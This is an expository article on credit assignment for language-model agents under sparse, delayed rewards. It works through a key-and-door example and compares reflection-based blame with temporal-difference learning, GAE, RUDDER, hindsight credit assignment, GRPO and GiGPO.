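# Credit assignment for language-model agents with sparse, delayed rewards: reflection compared with reinforcement learning

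## One score at the end of many actions

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of an agent's actions led to the outcome it received. The problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to receive more. Thinking Machines' article *On-Policy Distillation* uses the common example of chess. It compares reinforcement learning to playing without a coach, where the player learns the result once per match but not which moves decided it.

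Language models meet the same problem when they work as agents. An agent, in this sense, is a language model that acts in an environment over several turns. At each turn the model writes an output, which may be a call to a tool such as a web search or a shell command, and the environment returns an observation, such as a page of results or an error message. One run at a task is an attempt, and the full record of the attempt is its trajectory. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes a trajectory as

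τ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, o_T, a_T)

where o₀ is the task prompt, each a is an output of the agent and each later o is the environment's reply. The agent receives a single reward R(τ) when the interaction ends and nothing before then. This is an outcome reward. Often a program computes it, for example by running a test suite or comparing the final answer with a known one. Such a reward can rank a successful trajectory above a failed one, but, as *TRACE* (2026) points out, it cannot separate the useful tool calls from the redundant or harmful ones inside the same trajectory.

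The term "credit assignment" goes back to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how a machine that has won a game should divide the credit among the vast number of decisions that led to the win. He discussed an earlier program by Friedberg that was designed to write short computer programs by trial and error. When a random program of 64 instructions happened to work, Friedberg's program strengthened each instruction in its place. This method took roughly a thousand times longer than pure chance. Minsky thought the credit belonged to groups of instructions working together, so rewarding them one by one taught the machine very little. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) collects six later restatements of Minsky's question and concludes that researchers agree on the informal idea but disagree on how to quantify it.

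### Sparse and delayed

Pignatelli and colleagues note that the literature often confuses sparse rewards with delayed ones. A reward is sparse when it is zero almost everywhere, so that most of the agent's actions bring no signal. A reward is delayed when it arrives long after the action that determined it. A combination lock gives sparse but prompt feedback, because nearly every setting fails and the right one opens the lock at once. A shower far from the boiler gives delayed feedback that is not sparse, because every turn of the tap changes the temperature half a minute later.

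Agents on long tasks usually face both sparse and delayed rewards. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), a report on training a tool-using agent, describes how a wrong tool call early in an attempt may become visible only many turns later.

A reward can be finely graded and still arrive only at the end. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to operate a Linux terminal and scored each attempt by the number of automatic checks it passed, divided by 20. An unfinished attempt that passes ten checks earns 0.5 and one that passes two earns 0.1, where a pass-or-fail grade would give both zero. Yang and colleagues call this a dense process reward, but the agent still receives one score after its last action, and a critic (a second model trained to estimate future reward) has to spread it over the turns. Finer grading may well have helped. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set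 of 89 terminal tasks, their main run with graded rewards reached 64.0%. Their run with pass-or-fail rewards peaked at 47.2%, below the 49.4% of a model trained only on examples. But the two runs also differed in their starting model and training tasks, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of grading alone.

### State, policy, value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has standard terms for describing how much one action contributed to an outcome. The state s is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next. The policy π(a | s) describes the agent's behaviour as the probability that it takes action a in state s. A language model's policy depends on both its weights and its prompt, so a developer can change it by training the model or by adding advice to the prompt. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) build much of their survey, *The Rise of Verbal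 Reinforcement Learning*, on this difference. Written feedback can guide a model while it runs without changing its weights, or it can be used in training to change them.

With one reward at the end and no discount for waiting, the remaining definitions are short:

- The value of a state, V(s) = E[R | s], is the average final reward the agent can expect from s if it goes on behaving as it does now.
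- The action value, Q(s, a) = E[R | s, a], is the same average when the agent takes action a first and then carries on as usual.
- The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better that action is than the agent's average behaviour in the same state.

V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the agent might take, each weighted by its probability, so the advantages in any one state, weighted the same way, average to zero. If one of these actions has a positive advantage, another must have a negative one, and if the agent has only one possible action, its advantage is zero.

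*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) treats credit assignment in reinforcement learning as typically a matter of estimating the advantage. Pignatelli and colleagues list the advantage as one of nine common measures and leave open which should be called credit. The measures differ largely in whether they compare an action with the agent's average behaviour, a particular alternative action, or what would otherwise have happened under the same luck. A statement that step 7 caused the failure therefore means little unless we know what step 7 is being compared with.

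### A corridor with a key and a door

For example, suppose an agent crosses a corridor in ten actions. At action 1, it either takes a key or walks past it, each with probability one half. It walks for actions 2 to 9. At action 10, it tries a locked door and receives a reward of 1 if it has the key and 0 otherwise.

We calculate the values backwards from the door. An agent with the key is certain to get in, so every state after action 1 has value 1 if the agent has the key, and 0 if it doesn't. At the start, the agent has an even chance of getting the key with action 1, so V = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. Subtracting V from Q gives the true advantages.

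| Moment | V(s) | Action | Q(s, a) | A(s, a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.5 | take the key | 1 | +0.5 |
| Action 1 | 0.5 | walk past it | 0 | −0.5 |
| Actions 2 to 9, with the key | 1 | walk | 1 | 0 |
| Actions 2 to 9, without the key | 0 | walk | 0 | 0 |
| Action 10, with the key | 1 | try the door | 1 | 0 |
| Action 10, without the key | 0 | try the door | 0 | 0 |

All the credit goes to action 1. Trying the door has an advantage of zero even when the door stays shut, because by then the agent could do nothing better. In a successful attempt, the ten advantages add up to 0.5, the gap between the reward of 1 and the 0.5 that the agent could expect at the start. The advantages account for the whole gap because nothing in the corridor is random. If the lock jammed at random, part of the gap would come from luck rather than from any action.

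The figures also depend on how the agent currently behaves. If it took the key nine times in ten, the starting value would be 0.9, the advantage of taking the key would be +0.1, and the advantage of walking past it would be −0.9. For an agent that always takes the key, the advantage of doing so is zero, even though no attempt could succeed without the key. Pignatelli and colleagues use a similar example, in which the first action alone decides the outcome, to argue that credit should reflect how necessary an action was as well as whether it was part of a good course of play.

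The corridor is a simplified Key-to-Door, a task from *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018) that became a standard test. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) describes its three phases: the agent can pick up a key in one room, then collects apples for small immediate rewards, and finally can open a door for 5 points if it has the key. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learned to collect the apples but not to fetch the key reliably. *Look Back* (2026) still uses a one-dimensional version with random distracting rewards between the key and the door. The task most similar to the corridor is in *Retrospective In-Context Learning*, where an agent on a row of cells must go left for a key and then right to a door. That layout is simple enough to calculate the true advantages exactly. The corridor is about as easy as credit assignment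 over a delay can get, because it has no apples or random rewards.

### What the text leaves out

So far we have assumed that the agent knows what state it is in. A language-model agent sees only text, which may omit facts that decide the outcome. This is called partial observability. The environment is in some state s, and the agent receives an observation o that depends on s but does not contain all of it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives several examples. An agent working with a database sees the results of its queries but not the database itself. An agent working with files knows only about the ones it has listed or opened. A web page may depend on session data and server logic that the agent never sees.

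Many agents, including the terminal agent that Yang and colleagues tested, summarise their own history when it grows too long, and a summary can drop a detail from the first turn. In the corridor, that detail could be the key. If the summary omits it, an agent at action 5 cannot tell a state worth 1 from a state worth 0. Its best estimate from the text is 0.5, and that does not change before it reaches the door.

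Partial observability also makes it harder to assign blame. Zhang distinguishes an agent that had the information and chose badly from one that lacked the information and couldn't get it. A third agent may have spent a turn gathering information, which was sensible even if it found nothing useful. All three can produce a failed trajectory with a step that looks bad.

Anyone who reads the transcript afterwards faces the same gap, and Zhang gives a small example of how severe it can be. A hidden coin determines the agent's action, X on heads and Y on tails. The coin never appears in the transcript, and every attempt earns a reward of 1. In one possible world, X would also have worked on tails but Y would have failed on heads, so X is better by half a point on average. In another, the reverse holds and Y is better by half a point. Both worlds produce the same transcripts and scores, so no method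 that uses only text, actions and rewards can determine even which action is better, however many transcripts it collects. Real tasks are seldom this extreme, but the example rules out any general guarantee for credit assigned from the transcript alone.

### How long real attempts are

Ten actions are few by current standards. According to Zhang, a typical agent attempt takes 10 to over 100 turns and uses 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more (a token is a word or a piece of one), with one reward at the end. These ranges vary widely by type of task.

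| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic, no tools) | 1 | 200–800 |
| ALFWorld and WebShop (text-based household tasks, a simulated shop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| WebArena (navigating websites) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| SWE-bench (repairing real software) | 20 to over 100 | 100,000 to over 500,000 |
| OSWorld (using a desktop computer) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

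These figures are only orders of magnitude. Zhang reports averages of about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt for one SWE-bench setup. An agent's upper limit can be far above its average use. The terminal agent of Yang and colleagues could make more than 300 tool calls on a task, but its average during training levelled off near 21 calls and about 18,300 tokens.

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt is. Yang and colleagues compare that one bit with the hundreds of hours of sandbox computing that a single batch of their attempts takes. The result carries even less information when success is rare, about 0.29 bits per attempt for an agent that succeeds one time in twenty. Picking out one responsible turn among 64 takes six bits if the learner knows nothing beforehand. That would require at least six attempts even if each were a perfectly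 chosen experiment, and ordinary attempts are far from perfectly chosen. A reader who already knows that locked doors need keys starts with much of the missing information, which is the main reason to hope that a language model could find the responsible turn by reading.

Four kinds of method try to supply information that the single score leaves out. The first averages over many attempts, either by learning the values of states (temporal-difference learning) or by comparing a group of attempts at the same task, so that actions which tend to precede success slowly gain credit. The second has a model read the trajectory, write a reflection on what went right or wrong, and revise the agent's strategy for next time. The third restores an earlier point of an attempt, changes one thing and runs on from there. *SERO* (2026) saves a snapshot of the simulator at every state the agent visits for this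 purpose. The fourth turns written feedback into a training signal for the weights, as *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* does with error messages and judges' comments.

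## Why the action nearest the failure gets the blame

An agent that walks past the key in the corridor receives no reward, and its transcript ends with "the door is locked". By the true advantages, action 1 deserves all the blame and action 10 none. Someone who had only the transcript would probably look for the error at the door first. There are good reasons to expect both people and language models to blame the action nearest the failure, but direct evidence that they usually do is harder to find.

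### Reading back from the locked door

The message "the door is locked" appears at action 10 because that is when the agent discovered the state it was already in. The guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that blaming the last visible error "confuses detection with cause".

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, give a realistic case in which several agents work together on a web search. The last agent reports "no results found" and gets the blame, although an earlier agent had made the query too narrow. Ma and colleagues call this error frequent but don't count how often it happens. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, looked for a similar error in 48,000 runs in which six open models diagnosed faults in cloud software. In this error, which they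 call "confused provenance", the model blames the component that detected a symptom instead of the one that produced it. The error appeared across the models, with few clear differences between them. However, it concerns where in a system the fault lies, so it is only indirect evidence about which point in an attempt a reader would blame.

The real fault may also leave no trace in the transcript. Suppose the corridor's transcript records only what the agent does. Walking past the key then reads "you walk forward", exactly like actions 2 to 9. A reader may guess that the door needed a key, but can't tell that the agent passed one, or when. Even if the opening line mentions a key on a hook, the reader has to notice that the agent never took it, and a missing action is probably harder to notice than an error message.

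Omissions are common in practice, but many can still be corrected when the attempt ends, unlike the one in the corridor. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents that often stopped early and handed the task back unfinished. They replayed 596 failed attempts and checked, at each point, whether the correct remaining actions could still produce the right result. The agent's actions made success impossible in only 66 of the failures. In the other 530, the agent could still have succeeded when it gave up, so it is reasonable to blame the end of the attempt, whereas in the corridor this is wrong because the agent can't go back for the key.

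The share of failures with a point of no return also varied widely. It was about 2% on retail tasks and 36% on airline tasks for one agent, and 87% on telecom support tasks for another. A reader who always blames the last step will therefore seem right much more often on some tasks than on others.

One early mistake can also cause a series of later ones. If the corridor agent doesn't stop at the locked door, it might rattle the handle, look under the mat for a spare key and guess a code on the keypad, getting an error message each time. The transcript would then have four visible failures at the end and one early mistake that produced no error message. If nothing at the door could have worked, the advantage of every late action is still zero. A reader who treats each error as a separate mistake may write four lessons about doors without mentioning the key.

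*HPFA* (2026), a method for tracing failures in reasoning, defines the root cause as the earliest step whose replacement could lead to success. Any later step that could also have rescued the attempt counts as a consequence. Finding the root cause becomes harder as the chain grows. *AgentEval* (2026) describes a system that scores each step of a workflow and searches upstream from a failure. In about a third of its wrong attributions, the true cause was at least three steps upstream. Most of the wrong attributions, though, were only one step away from the true cause.

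Blaming the first error is no more reliable. *AgentRx* (2026) re-examines a failure that human annotators had blamed on step 3, where a browsing agent could not open some documents. The system recovered by switching tools. The attempt failed because another agent later saved a file to the wrong path, and the steps that followed relied on data that did not exist.

### Choices that follow the last outcome

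The best-known evidence of recency in language models comes from experiments on repeated choices. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 110 people on four tasks. In each task, the player chose between options A and B 100 times and, after every choice, saw the payoffs of both the chosen and the unchosen option. Some versions of the models had the earlier rounds only as past messages in a conversation, while others received a complete list of past choices and payoffs in every prompt.

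Horowitz and Plonsky then checked how often each player's choices matched three simple rules. The figures are averages over the four tasks, in percent.

| Rule | Gemini, full list | Gemini, conversation | GPT, full list | GPT, conversation | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose whatever paid more last time | 84 | 91 | 82 | 78 | 67 |
| Repeat a choice that paid, otherwise switch | 62 | 76 | 71 | 88 | 50 |
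| Choose whatever has paid more on average | 67 | 57 | 61 | 51 | 65 |

The first two rules use only the latest round. For every version of the models, one of these rules fits better than either rule fits people. In one task, option A always paid 0, while option B paid 1 nine times in ten and otherwise lost 10. Option B averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 per round, so A is slightly better. After a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided B for one round and then went back to it. People reacted over a longer stretch of rounds, though they also chose B too often.

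This is fairly strong evidence about how these two models chose, but weak evidence about how any model assigns blame. Each choice produced its outcome immediately, so it was always clear which action had caused which outcome, and Horowitz and Plonsky did not ask the models to explain anything. In the corridor, an agent with the same habit would judge a strategy by its latest result. It might abandon a good strategy after one unlucky attempt, but it could still correctly blame the missing key. The two models were also inexpensive ones from 2024, well behind current systems, and Horowitz and Plonsky say that progress in the field calls for repeated re-evaluation.

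*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tested which of an opponent's past moves could be recovered from the internal activity of an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, during repeated games. By round 15, the first and last moves were the easiest to recover and the middle ones the hardest. If reading a transcript works the same way, which is far from certain, the key at action 1 would be easier to notice than a mistake at action 5, even though it is further from the failure.

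### Corrections and explanations

People have trouble with delayed outcomes too. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied 26 people who each played six games of naval strategy. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, the player divided five aircraft between defending one carrier and attacking another, with advice from two AI systems. The final score appeared at the end, although players could follow the running scores on the screen.

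Players scored highest when they sent out defenders late and gradually, and the timing of their attacks mattered less. Yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same defensive strategy. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players often didn't identify the decisions that had caused the failure.

The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on what the players did next. Parakh and Feigh did not analyse the players' answers to open questions, asked after each game, about what they would do differently. They suggest that players may have blamed a weak defence and held back their attackers to keep aircraft in reserve. If so, the players identified a reasonable cause but chose a poor remedy. The strategy treated as best was the one that scored highest in these games, and it was not proven optimal. The experiment also doesn't show a bias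 towards late actions, because the players changed a less important kind of decision, which is different from blaming whatever they had done last.

The most direct evidence on where a model places blame points to early actions rather than the one nearest the failure. Naagarajan and Streif asked GPT-4o to name the decisive step in 39 failed airline attempts. In the 32 attempts with at least six steps, it named one of the first two steps 18 times. The benchmark's own label was usually near the end, where the agent gave up.

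The wording of the prompt greatly changed which step the model blamed. Naagarajan and Streif gave the same airline attempts to another model, Mistral Small 24B, with two different prompts. When the prompt explained that giving up counts as the decisive step if the agent just stops, the step the model picked moved, on average, from 28% to 73% of the way through the attempt. A developer who asks only "what went wrong?" hasn't specified what kind of cause the model should look for.

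Newer models have a related weakness. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) used models including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to diagnose failures from very long records. They argue that such judges tend to settle on a plausible explanation and leave important evidence unread, often because it is far from the visible failure. Telling Opus 4.8 to keep looking for new evidence improved its diagnoses on the longest records much more than telling it to reconsider its answer. We would expect this if the model started at the error message and stopped too soon, but the paper doesn't report whether the wrong answers fell too early or too late. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that recent models named the annotated step in only 25% to 52% of transcripts, but these accuracy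 figures don't show the direction of the errors either.

A general bias towards blaming late actions is a reasonable hypothesis about current models, but none of these studies has established it. To test it properly, researchers would take failures whose decisive step is known from reruns, ask current models to identify that step, and measure how many steps too early or too late each wrong answer is.

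### The mug and the desk lamp

An agent can explain its failure incorrectly and still succeed on the next attempt, as an example from *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) shows. The agent wrote a reflection after each failed attempt and read it before the next one. In this example, a household task, it had to examine a mug with a desk lamp.

The agent searched the drawers and then went to desk 1, where it saw a mug and a lamp. It took the mug, then began looking for a lamp as though it had not just seen one. It tried to go to desk 1, where it already was, and nothing happened, so it went to desk 2. That desk held an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils, but the agent wrote that it had found a lamp and tried twice to use it. Nothing happened either time, and the attempt failed.

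The agent failed because it tried to use the lamp at desk 2 when the lamp was on desk 1. In its reflection, however, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. Shinn and colleagues give the same explanation in their caption, attributing the failure to inefficient planning. But on the second attempt, the agent went to desk 1, took the mug first again, switched on the lamp and succeeded, so the order of search had not been the problem.

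The useful part of the reflection was almost certainly a different sentence, which recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. The reflection also told the agent to go there. A lesson can therefore help even if it names the wrong cause, so a successful retry is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right. The agent blamed the plan it had made at the start, not its last action. The real mistake came just before the error messages at the end.

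The location helped because the second attempt took place in the same room, with the lamp in the same place. In a different room, the agent would have only the advice to find the lamp before the mug, which would not stop it from walking away from a lamp it had already seen. The agent might also have succeeded on the second attempt without any reflection. One could test this by repeating the attempt several times with only the location, several times with only the advice about order, and several times with neither.

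## Credit from many attempts by temporal-difference learning and group comparison

Repeating an attempt many times can show whether a lesson helped. Statistical methods of credit assignment extend this to every action by comparing the scores that followed each choice.

### What averaging can do

Averaging over many attempts reduces the effect of luck. Suppose the lock in the corridor jams in one attempt out of five, whatever the agent does. Someone who reads a single jammed attempt may conclude that the agent took the wrong key. Over many attempts, the average reward settles at 0.8 when the agent takes the key and at 0 when it walks past it, so the benefit of taking the key is clear despite the jams. The typical error in the 0.8 is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts with the key, so it falls from about 0.13 after ten attempts to about 0.013 after a thousand.

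Averaging also doesn't require understanding the task, so it can find causes that nobody would have guessed. If the transcript called the key a "blick" and the door a "dax", a reader would have no reason to connect them, but the averages would be the same.

The averages measure causation as well as correlation, under conditions that a language-model agent often meets. The model picks its output partly at random, so each decision is a small randomised experiment. When attempts share the same transcript up to a decision and then diverge, only the random draw separates them, so a difference in average score that persists over many attempts is an effect of the choice. Zhang states two conditions for such comparisons in recorded attempts: nothing hidden may influence both the choice and the outcome, and each action must have some chance of occurring. The hidden coin described earlier breaks the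 first condition because it decides the agent's action. An agent that never takes the key breaks the second, so it cannot learn what the key is worth, however many attempts it makes.

### Learning from a change in expectation

Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates the value of every state and learns from changes in that estimate during an attempt. Richard Sutton developed the method and shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. In Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning*, he calls TD learning "the best thing I ever did" and traces it to research on animals. An animal that presses a bar for food hears the machinery before the food arrives, and the sound soon becomes a reward itself. His collaborator Andrew Barto described TD learning to Communications of the ACM as an algorithm for the problem of delayed reward.

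Sutton has applied the argument to much longer delays. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him about a company founder whose only payoff comes after ten years. Sutton replied that the founder predicts eventual success, that progress raises the prediction, and that the rise rewards the steps that led to it. This describes TD learning well once the predictions are good. Unlike the founder, though, a new agent can't already recognise progress and has to learn what it looks like from the same rare outcomes.

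More broadly, Sutton favours methods that improve with more computation over methods that depend on human input (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, 2026). He sees no conflict in principle between existing knowledge and learning from experience, but thinks researchers attached to existing knowledge have tended to neglect learning. This argument counts against having a language model read a transcript and identify the mistake, because that relies heavily on existing knowledge. But Sutton also told Patel that language models are the wrong starting point for learning from experience, so his views hardly support training them with TD.

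The TD rule follows from the definition of value. From state s_t, the agent's next action brings an immediate reward r_t, usually zero, and a new state s_{t+1}. If the values are correct, the value of s_t equals the average of what comes next:

V(s_t) = E[r_t + γV(s_{t+1})]

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. In the corridor it is 1. In any single attempt the two sides usually differ, and the difference is the TD error:

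δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The simplest method, TD(0), corrects the old estimate by a fraction α of the error, called the step size:

V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + αδ_t

The TD error also measures credit. If the values are correct, the average of δ_t over attempts in which the agent takes action a in state s is the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s).

Suppose that every value in the corridor starts at zero, that α is 0.1, and that states with and without the key have separate entries. In the first successful attempt, every estimate equals the next one until the door opens, so the only nonzero error is δ₁₀ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The value of standing at the door with the key rises to 0.1. In the second, the state one step earlier leads to a state worth 0.1, so its value rises to 0.01.

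Credit thus moves back one state per successful attempt. After nine successes, the state at the door has a value of 0.61, but the state just after taking the key has a value of only 0.1⁹, or 10⁻⁹. The latter takes about 87 successes to pass 0.5, or about 174 attempts if half of them succeed. A step size of 1 would raise it to 1 in nine successes, but then a single jammed lock would reset the value of the state at the door to 0.

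Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, proved that temporal-difference methods converge in special cases. The best-known guarantee applies when the agent's behaviour stays fixed and a table stores one value estimate per state. TD(0) then converges to the true values if the attempts keep visiting every state and the step sizes shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The guarantee does not extend to a large neural network that estimates values for an agent whose behaviour changes as it trains.

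### Carrying credit further back

TD(λ) speeds this up by letting each error correct all the earlier states in the attempt. A state k steps before the error receives λᵏ of the correction, where λ lies between 0 and 1. Over a whole attempt, the value of s_t changes by α times

δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 0.9, the first success raises the value of the state just after taking the key by 0.1 × 0.9⁸ = 0.043. Under TD(0), that state's value was one billionth after nine successes.

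Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) assigns this same sum to action a_t as its credit. GAE is usually used with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that trains a policy together with a critic and limits how far each update can change the policy. At λ = 0, an action's credit is its own TD error. At λ = 1 with no discount, the errors telescope to R − V(s_t), the final reward minus the critic's estimate of it at step t. As λ rises, the credit depends less on the critic, which may be wrong, and more on the actual outcome, which includes the luck of every later step.

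In the first successful attempt in the corridor, all values are still zero, so the only nonzero temporal-difference error is δ₁₀ = 1. With λ = 0.9, the door action gets an advantage of 1, action 5 gets 0.9⁵ = 0.59 and the key action gets 0.9⁹ = 0.39. The true advantages are 0, 0 and 0.5. The GAE formula therefore produces a recency bias when the critic is untrained. In a failed attempt, all errors are zero, so walking past the key gets 0 instead of −0.5. The recency bias disappears once the critic has learned, because taking the key then raises the value from 0.5 to 1 and all later errors are zero. The key action then gets exactly 0.5 for any λ.

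The untrained critic is a bigger problem on longer tasks. In a 64-turn attempt, a λ of 0.9 passes about 0.1% of the final error back to the first turn, while 0.99 passes back 53%. If each token counted as a step, even 0.99 would pass back almost nothing over a few thousand tokens. Methods for agents therefore often treat a whole turn as one action and give all its tokens the same credit.

### Two answers to very long delays

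RUDDER, a method from 2019, avoids slow propagation from state to state. It trains a network on complete attempts to predict the final reward from the part of an attempt seen so far. It then uses the change in the prediction at each step as an immediate reward. *TRACE* summarises RUDDER as moving delayed rewards to the decisions that make the outcome predictable. In the corridor, a trained network would predict 0.5 at the start and 1 as soon as the agent has the key, so the key action would receive a reward of +0.5 and the door action would receive 0.

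The door is as far away as before, but the network now learns its prediction for every state directly from final rewards. The state just after taking the key is always followed by a reward of 1, and the network can learn this without waiting for its predictions for the eight states in between to improve. However, this works only if its predictions take the key into account. Until they do, the prediction jumps only when the door opens, and the door action gets the credit.

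Hindsight credit assignment, also from 2019, asks how much the outcome reveals about the action. Let h(a | s, R) be the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that the attempt ended with reward R. By Bayes' rule,

A(s, a) = E[(h(a | s, R) / π(a | s) − 1) R | s]

where the average runs over attempts that pass through s. In the corridor, the agent takes the key half the time, but someone who knows that the attempt succeeded can be certain that it did. The ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2 in the half of attempts that succeed, and the failures contribute nothing because their reward is zero. The advantage is therefore 0.5 × (2 − 1) × 1 = 0.5. For walking past the key the ratio is 0 in those same successes, which gives −0.5. The outcome reveals nothing new about walking with the key or trying the door, so their ratio is 1 and their credit is 0.

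The formula doesn't include time or distance, so the key would get 0.5 in a corridor of any length. However, the method has to learn h, which is hard when an action is a paragraph of text that the agent may never write again. HCAPO, a recent descendant for language agents, uses a language model's hindsight reasoning to help with this.

### Comparing a group of attempts

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) needs no critic. It starts from the policy gradient, an older result about how to change a model's parameters θ so as to raise its average reward:

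∇E[R] = E[(R − b) Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t)]

Each ∇log π(a_t | s_t) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action a_t more likely. A successful attempt makes all of its actions more likely, and the average over many attempts points towards higher reward. The baseline b can be any number that does not depend on the agent's actions. Subtracting it leaves the average unchanged because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the directions, weighted by those probabilities, sum to zero. A good baseline reduces the noise, and the best simple choice is close to the average reward for the task.

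GRPO estimates this average by running G attempts at the same task. If attempt i earns R_i, every action in it receives

A_i = (R_i − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then uses PPO's clipped update. For each token, it multiplies A_i by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2.

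If the agent has the key in four of eight attempts at the corridor, the mean reward is 0.5, so every action in a successful attempt gets +0.5 and every action in a failed one gets −0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is also 0.5, would turn these into +1 and −1, but the table leaves out this step so that the figures are comparable.

| Credit in a successful attempt | Action 1 (take the key) | Action 5 (walk) | Action 10 (try the door) |
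|---|---|---|---|
| True advantage | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| One-step TD error, values at zero | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GAE with λ = 0.9, values at zero | 0.39 | 0.59 | 1 |
| GAE with any λ, values learned | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Group comparison, four successes in eight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If all eight attempts earn the same score, each gets zero credit and the agent learns nothing from the group. An agent that succeeds one time in twenty fails all eight attempts in 66% of its groups.

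### Why the error is noise, and how it grows

Group comparison gives the door action 0.5 too much in a success and takes away 0.5 too much in a failure, but these errors do not push the agent in any consistent direction. Suppose that at action 5 the agent whistles or stays silent with equal probability, and that whistling has no effect. Either choice gets +0.5 if the agent has the key and −0.5 if it doesn't. Over many attempts the two choices gain and lose equally, so the updates cancel. But taking the key always gets +0.5 and walking past it always gets −0.5, so these updates add up.

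In a single group, however, whistling may match success by chance and look exactly as important as the key. With four successes and four failures, the probability is 1 in 128 that one of the two choices at action 5 occurs in all the successes and none of the failures. In a corridor with 63 such irrelevant choices, the chance of at least one perfect match is about 39%. A second group would almost always rule out a chance match, because the same irrelevant choice has a 1 in 256 chance, or about 0.4%, of matching perfectly again in the same direction.

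If one action matters and every action adds a similar amount of noise, the variance of the update grows in proportion to the number of actions. An attempt ten times as long then needs about ten times as many repetitions for the same precision, and each repetition takes more compute. *TRACE* cites high variance as one reason outcome rewards lose their usefulness over tens or hundreds of tool calls.

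The cancellation is exact only for the plain policy gradient, so the full GRPO algorithm can be biased as well as noisy. Subtracting a mean that includes the attempt's own reward is harmless, since it only shrinks the average update by a factor of 1 − 1/G. Dividing by σ changes how much each task counts but, with pass-or-fail rewards, not the direction of its average update. In a group of eight attempts, a lone success gets +2.6, while each success gets +1 if four succeed. Clipping can introduce bias, and so can the common practice of dividing each attempt's update by its number of tokens, which penalises a bad action less in a long failure than in a short one.

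### Comparing actions taken in the same state

Comparing actions only with others taken in the same state can reduce the noise. GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization) finds states that occur more than once in a group of attempts. It scores each action taken in a repeated state by comparing the rewards that followed it with those that followed the other actions taken there. It then adds this step-level score to the GRPO score for the whole attempt.

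In the corridor, all eight attempts share the starting state, where taking the key scores +0.5 and walking past it −0.5. The four attempts that reach action 5 with the key all succeed, so walking there gets a step-level score of 0. Adding the successful attempt's own +0.5 gives totals of 1.0 for taking the key and 0.5 for walking at action 5. Walking still gets undeserved credit, but now less than taking the key. If the agent's observation doesn't mention the key, all eight attempts appear to be in the same state at action 5. Walking then scores +0.5 in the successes and −0.5 in the failures, so the comparison adds only noise. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem of merging states that differ in a fact the task depends on.

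GiGPO has done well on tasks where states recur. Li and colleagues report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GiGPO scored 86.7% on the household tasks of ALFWorld, against 72.8% with GRPO, and 65.0% against 56.8% on the simulated shop WebShop. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage, but its GRPO figures for this model match those of Li and colleagues to the decimal in every ALFWorld category. The figures probably come from the same runs, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation.

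On web search, by contrast, GiGPO did worse than GRPO. *TRACE* tested it under the name GiGRPO with two models on four search benchmarks, and it scored below GRPO in all eight comparisons. GiGPO averaged 26.5 and GRPO 29.5 with a 4-billion-parameter model, and 29.7 and 32.5 with a 30-billion-parameter model. Two search agents rarely reach the same page with the same history, so GiGPO may have had few repeated states to compare. This would explain a tie with GRPO but not a loss. Part of the gap may be chance, since these were single training runs.

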